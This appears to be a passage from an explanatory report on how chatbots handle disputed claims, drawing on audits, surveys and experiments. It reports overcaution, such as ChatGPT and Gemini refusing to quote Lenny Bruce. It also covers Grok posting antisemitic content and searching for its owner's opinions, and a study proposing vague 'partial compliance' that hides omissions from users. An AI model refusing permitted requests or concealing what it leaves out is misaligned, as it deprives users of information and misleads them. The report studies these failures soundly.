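A defender of Claude's first response could say that a model ought to weigh claims before passing them on. A list that puts a retracted paper next to a rumour is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to get vaccinated. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) gives a reason to worry about such lists. It argues that scientists judge claims outside their own speciality partly by knowing which colleagues to trust, and that they learn this mostly face to face, which models cannot do. To demonstrate the weakness, the researchers built custom versions of ChatGPT that drew on fringe scientific claims. These were easy to build and wrote as fluently as any other chatbot. An uploaded framework that looks only for signs of deception might have a similar effect.

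But if models are bad at judging fringe science, they also have little basis for confidently dismissing a claim or refusing to name it. The answer Hargadon got from the developer interface dealt with both problems by naming the disputed points and describing the evidence for them as weak.

Hargadon's historical examples have a selection problem. He cites the invasion of Iraq, the sinking of the Lusitania, the My Lai massacre and the laboratory claim as cases in which scepticism turned out to be right. The laboratory claim has become respectable, but nobody has established it. The sceptics were right in the other three cases, but a fair count would also include suspicions that were never borne out.

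#### Do models cave in or dig in?

In that conversation, Claude may also have been reacting more to the user's scepticism than to the topic of vaccines. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether models abandon scientific consensus when a user expresses doubt. The study used 135,000 single-turn answers from three small open models to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Each question came in versions ranging from neutral to strongly sceptical, and Cheon measured how often the answers used wording that asserts the consensus.

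On climate, none of the models shifted to presenting both sides as equally credible. Llama's rate of wording that asserted the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rose less, and Mistral's hardly changed. Tests of the models' internal activity suggested that Mistral barely detected the user's doubt. On vaccines, Llama's corrections of myths became slightly weaker under pressure. In longer conversations, over five increasingly sceptical turns about climate, Llama asserted established facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly.

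Hargadon described a similar mixture, in which a model conceded a great deal but kept rebutting an extreme claim he had never made. Cheon's results suggest that this can happen without any special rule about vaccines. But the models in Cheon's study were much smaller than Claude, and counting phrases is a rough way to measure a position.

Audits of health answers also find many cases of the opposite failing. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each about vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots usually answered even when the question leaned towards risky or unsupported advice, as eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports. Warnings to consult an expert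 appeared in 44 of Gemini's 50 answers and 28 of ChatGPT's. Taken alone, this audit would lead a company to tighten its medical rules, while Hargadon would lead it to loosen them.

None of these studies examines a minority position that a few qualified specialists hold on some evidence, like the claim about the fictional sleeping pill Dormavel. They test settled science, pseudoscience or common health myths, where the researchers can decide the right answer beforehand. Kirsten and colleagues point out that most benchmarks assume a single correct answer. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how seven chatbots responded to nine conspiracy theories, ends by calling for a discussion of how people want chatbots to answer such questions. Until people reach some agreement on that, researchers testing minority positions will have no agreed way to mark the answers.

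### Lenny Bruce's missing jokes

In 2024, ChatGPT and Gemini refused to give examples of Lenny Bruce's comedy, although no facts were in dispute. According to an essay in Time, ChatGPT said that it could not provide "slurs, blasphemous language, sexual language, or profanity", and that it shared information in a way "appropriate for all users". Bruce had been dead for decades, and New York had pardoned him in 2003 for his obscenity conviction.

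A refusal rate would count this the same as a refusal to write a limerick, and would not show what the user lost. Bruce's words were the evidence in his trial, so a reader who can't see them cannot judge whether the conviction was fair, and has to rely on the chatbot's description of him as "groundbreaking". Both chatbots answered well when asked who Bruce was, so an audit limited to that question would have missed the gap that appeared with the follow-up.

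The essay concedes that much of the filtered material is easy to find through a search engine or on YouTube, so the practical loss was small. The loss was also avoidable, because a chatbot could quote a short passage with a warning, or at least name the routines and describe what offended the police.

It is unclear whether current models still refuse. OpenAI now lets users override its rule against swearing, and refusals of harmless requests have fallen at several companies, so today's ChatGPT may well quote Bruce. But a change in the rules does not prove a change in behaviour, and no published test seems to have repeated the question. Anyone could repeat it in a minute, so this kind of case report is easier to check than Hargadon's.

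### Grok and its owner

Ball and Hackemann recount that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. The events that followed are unusually well documented because xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after an incident in May 2025, in which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about cats and cartoons. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, the company blamed the incident on a system prompt edit that violated its policies.

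Around the first weekend of July, xAI added lines to Grok's prompt instructing it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Fortune, 2025) and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness that day and paused the chatbot's replies.

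According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed the behavior on a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions for 16 hours. Musk attributed it to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". The new line and the old instructions were active at the same time and disappeared within hours of each other, so the timing fits either cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks the material Grok draws on probably contributed as well. Outsiders could see the new line in the published prompt within a day, but the prompt would not necessarily have shown them instructions that arrived through other code.

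Later that month, xAI reported another problem with Grok 4. When a user asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none but that xAI had made it, and then searched for what the company or Musk had said on the subject. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its announcement that it had adjusted the prompts. If, as xAI's account has it, nobody had told Grok to search for its owner's views, then an owner's opinions can reach users without any rule that an auditor could find.

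The July incident does not show that a chatbot which refuses less will end up praising Hitler. In a test reported by Quartz, Grok had answered in detail questions that most of the other chatbots declined, and Grok 4 Fast later wrote every critical flyer and limerick in the Oversight Board's audit. A rule about what to refuse differs from an instruction about which sources to trust. Telling a model to assume that the media are biased lowers the standing of one group of sources across every subject without lifting any restriction, so it is still a form of gatekeeping, carried out by a different party.

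Musk's defenders could say that he was correcting a slant that other companies had built into their models. Google had to apologise in 2024 after Gemini refused to generate images of white people, even for historical figures, probably because of a well-meant attempt to counter stereotypes. Google and Musk's company each pushed a model in a direction they favoured and had to disown the results, which is a reason to test such changes before release, whichever side they favour.

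Versions of Grok still differed after July. In November 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* found that the faster, non-reasoning versions of Grok 4 and 4.1 gave the paper's ethnonationalist statement average credibility scores of 70 to 75. Grok 3 gave it 30, and the highest score from another company's model was 45. Yet in Opper's test, Grok 4.1 Fast firmly supported the mainstream scientific view on the origin of Covid-19. Whether it treats a fringe claim as credible evidently depends on the claim, so users can infer little from its reliability on one subject about how it will handle another.

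## What missing information does to readers

How much a chatbot's omissions matter depends on how many people rely on its answers, and so far few people rely on chatbots for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call them their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette reports that weekly use is not rising in the UK or the US. People who follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it, so current users are probably better placed than most to notice missing information.

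However, far more people use generative AI for purposes other than news, such as asking about a sleeping pill. By 2025, weekly use for any purpose had reached 34% across six countries.

Many people who use chatbots for news don't regularly check the original source. In 27 countries, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news story behind its answer, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% use chatbots for news in those countries, so close to half of these users regularly click through, if they report their habits accurately. About a third of users ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low and readers most need a second opinion. If the model leaves out information, its assessment of a source may omit the same information.

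### Refusals and partial answers

People seem to prefer a doubtful answer to none. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans prepared responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct, some were false, and four of the five groups also received refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were much happier with them than with refusals. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.2 for unexplained refusals.

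Giving a reason for a refusal, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusal to 1.9 when participants saw only two refusals in the session. With four refusals, the reason made no significant difference. Refusals also did not increase trust in the system, since participants did not rate its other answers as more accurate.

The system in that experiment refused because it lacked knowledge. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested refusals on safety grounds in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Their 480 participants each rated eight responses to requests that could be innocent or malicious. For example, a user might ask for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book or to insult people. Participants liked full answers best, even when the assigned motive was malicious. Their next preference was what the researchers call partial compliance, a deliberately "vague, ambiguous, or incomplete"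 response with no sign of refusal. It provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal, and participants even rated it as more transparent.

Zheng and colleagues recommend answering in general terms and leaving out the harmful details without openly declining. This makes sense for a request about explosives, because the user gets some general chemistry without the recipe. For a contested claim, it would hide an omission that an open refusal would reveal. Users gave lower ratings to responses that openly declined and then offered related information, so a company that tunes its model to please users has some incentive to hide what it leaves out. The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested did not yet reward this vague style, and often ranked it last.

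### Public support for limits

Many people want chatbots to hold some things back. In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four features were to them in choosing an AI service (*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
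| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Safety filtering has more support than shaping answers to promote values. Companies should not treat the high score for accuracy as permission to drop disputed claims, because the question was only about reliable results. People who valued free speech more also cared more about safety measures, whereas studies of social media have often found that such people resist moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not regard a model's output as speech.

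A survey of 33 countries in October 2024 fits that suggestion. The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank that commissioned it, found strong support for governments and companies limiting generative AI, while more people wanted to leave social media alone. The think tank's director gives details in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, published by the American free speech group FIRE. In every country, fewer than half of respondents accepted AI content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. At most 38% accepted deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) of politicians. In every country except Taiwan, the most common preference was for governments and technology companies to regulate AI together.

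Americans are split on restricting false information online, whether or not AI produced it. In a 2025 Pew survey, 51% wanted the government to restrict it even if that limited freedom of information, and 60% wanted technology companies to act, according to MediaPost's *Support For Online Content Restrictions Slips Among Americans, Pew Finds*. Both figures had fallen since 2023. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports similar support for restricting extremely violent content, at 52% for government action and 58% for action by companies. In a January 2026 poll by FIRE, 72% of respondents were concerned that officials could use laws on AI content to suppress criticism of themselves.

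The surveys mostly cover content that people might create and publish, so they are a poor guide to what people want in answers to their own questions. Someone who wants to ban fake videos of politicians may still want a chatbot to mention a disputed drug study.

### One-sided answers

No published experiment appears to have directly measured how a chatbot's omission of a relevant fact affects readers. A direct test could give two groups the same answer about the invented sleeping pill Dormavel, except that only one version would mention the memory study. Weeks later, researchers would ask both groups what they knew about the drug's risks and whether they had looked for more information.

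The closest evidence is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that covered only benefits or only harms, which the researchers had built from text already in the search results. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

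The one-sided summaries had an effect even though the results listed a few lines away still included the other side. A chatbot's answer usually appears without such a list, which could make the effect larger. But these summaries promoted one side, and an answer that only leaves out one fact might have less influence.

Chatbots can also shift political opinions if someone has instructed them to argue. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute chat. Some models had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Others leaned left or right on the topic but were told only to stay on it and behave naturally. The hidden instruction moved opinions about 10.6 percentage points further towards the model's side than the natural conversations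 did. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. They measured opinions immediately afterwards and expect the effect of one conversation to fade.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) is less reassuring about models without instructions. Its participants moved towards a biased model's position, sometimes against their own party's. But on liberal-aligned topics, the supposedly neutral model also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The evidence is therefore stronger for the influence of deliberate instructions, like those xAI added to Grok's system prompt, than for that of a model's ordinary leanings. Neither experiment tested knowledge, though, and a conversation about policing can leave a person's opinion unchanged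 while still omitting an important fact.

Warning people in advance seems to help them resist political persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a short general warning before a model tried to change their minds. But a warning can also make people resist a correction. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), conversations with a model lowered agreement with common misconceptions by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the drop was smaller among people who had first read that the model was politically biased.

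### Blocked websites in Beijing

The best long-term evidence on missing information predates today's chatbots. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 with a sample of 1,400, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information.

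Some students also received encouragement for four months, including quizzes that paid $2.50 each and required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times. After the encouragement ended, they spent 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students who had received only access. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. These figures come from a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship.

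This modest amount of reading had lasting effects. According to the American Economic Association, the students knew more about current events and became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China. Lantern reports that, across all the outcomes, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile. Little of what they learned spread to other people. Chen and Yang conclude that censorship in China could survive even if many citizens gained free access.

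A student who tries to open a blocked site gets only an error, whereas a chatbot gives an answer in place of the missing source. Including a fact in that answer could therefore have more effect than unblocking a website. Someone who would never browse a foreign newspaper may still ask a chatbot about a protest and learn of the arrests from its answer. But if the answer leaves them out, the reader may be satisfied and have no reason to look further.

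The American Economic Association quotes Yang's conclusion: "We need to tell people where to look." A chatbot can do this in one sentence, by mentioning that a small study linked Dormavel to memory loss. Without that sentence, readers are much like the students who had access but no encouragement. They may be able to find the study with a single search, but nothing prompts them to look for it. The comparison has limits, because the students had grown up with censorship across nearly all their media, while most users of an American chatbot can also learn of a claim from a newspaper or a friend.

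### Three predictions

Critics of exclusion predict that it will narrow what people know. The Beijing results, the search summaries and low click-through rates make this plausible. But hardly anyone relies on chatbots alone for news, and most people will hear about a claim as famous as the laboratory leak some other way. The risk is greater for obscure claims. A patient may ask about a drug only once, and is unlikely to hear about a small study from anyone else. The search experiment is consistent with this, since summaries of benefits had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic.

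Another prediction is that exclusion drives people to less careful sources, such as a forum that promotes the claim without any of the evidence against it. Refusals annoy people, and participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* were least willing to use a chatbot again after a flat refusal. But neither that experiment nor the one by Nahar and colleagues tracked where people went next, so the claim that they turn to less careful sources is untested. The Beijing students made little use of alternatives when they got them, although nobody had just refused to answer their questions. The prediction also fits refusals much better than omissions, because readers seldom notice omissions.

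Answering people who already believe a falsehood works better than avoiding the subject, although defenders of exclusion predict that it protects people from harmful falsehoods. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the effect of arguing against conspiracy theories about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation in which the model argued against the theory lowered belief by about 7.5 points out of 100 more than a conversation about an irrelevant topic, which is a fair stand-in for a chatbot that avoids the subject.

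The same experiment shows the danger of answering without the necessary knowledge. The model's training text predated the killing, and in 34 of the conversations analysed it denied that Kirk was dead. Excluding those conversations hardly changed the average result, but this does not show what the 34 people came to believe. The model would have served them better by searching the web or saying it did not know.

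For people who have never heard a rumour, silence may still be better protection than a rebuttal, which has to repeat the rumour. The debunking result doesn't rule this out, because it comes from people who already believed the theory. This possibility is a reason not to raise an obscure falsehood unprompted, but a weak reason to avoid the subject when a user asks about it, since that user has usually heard the claim already.
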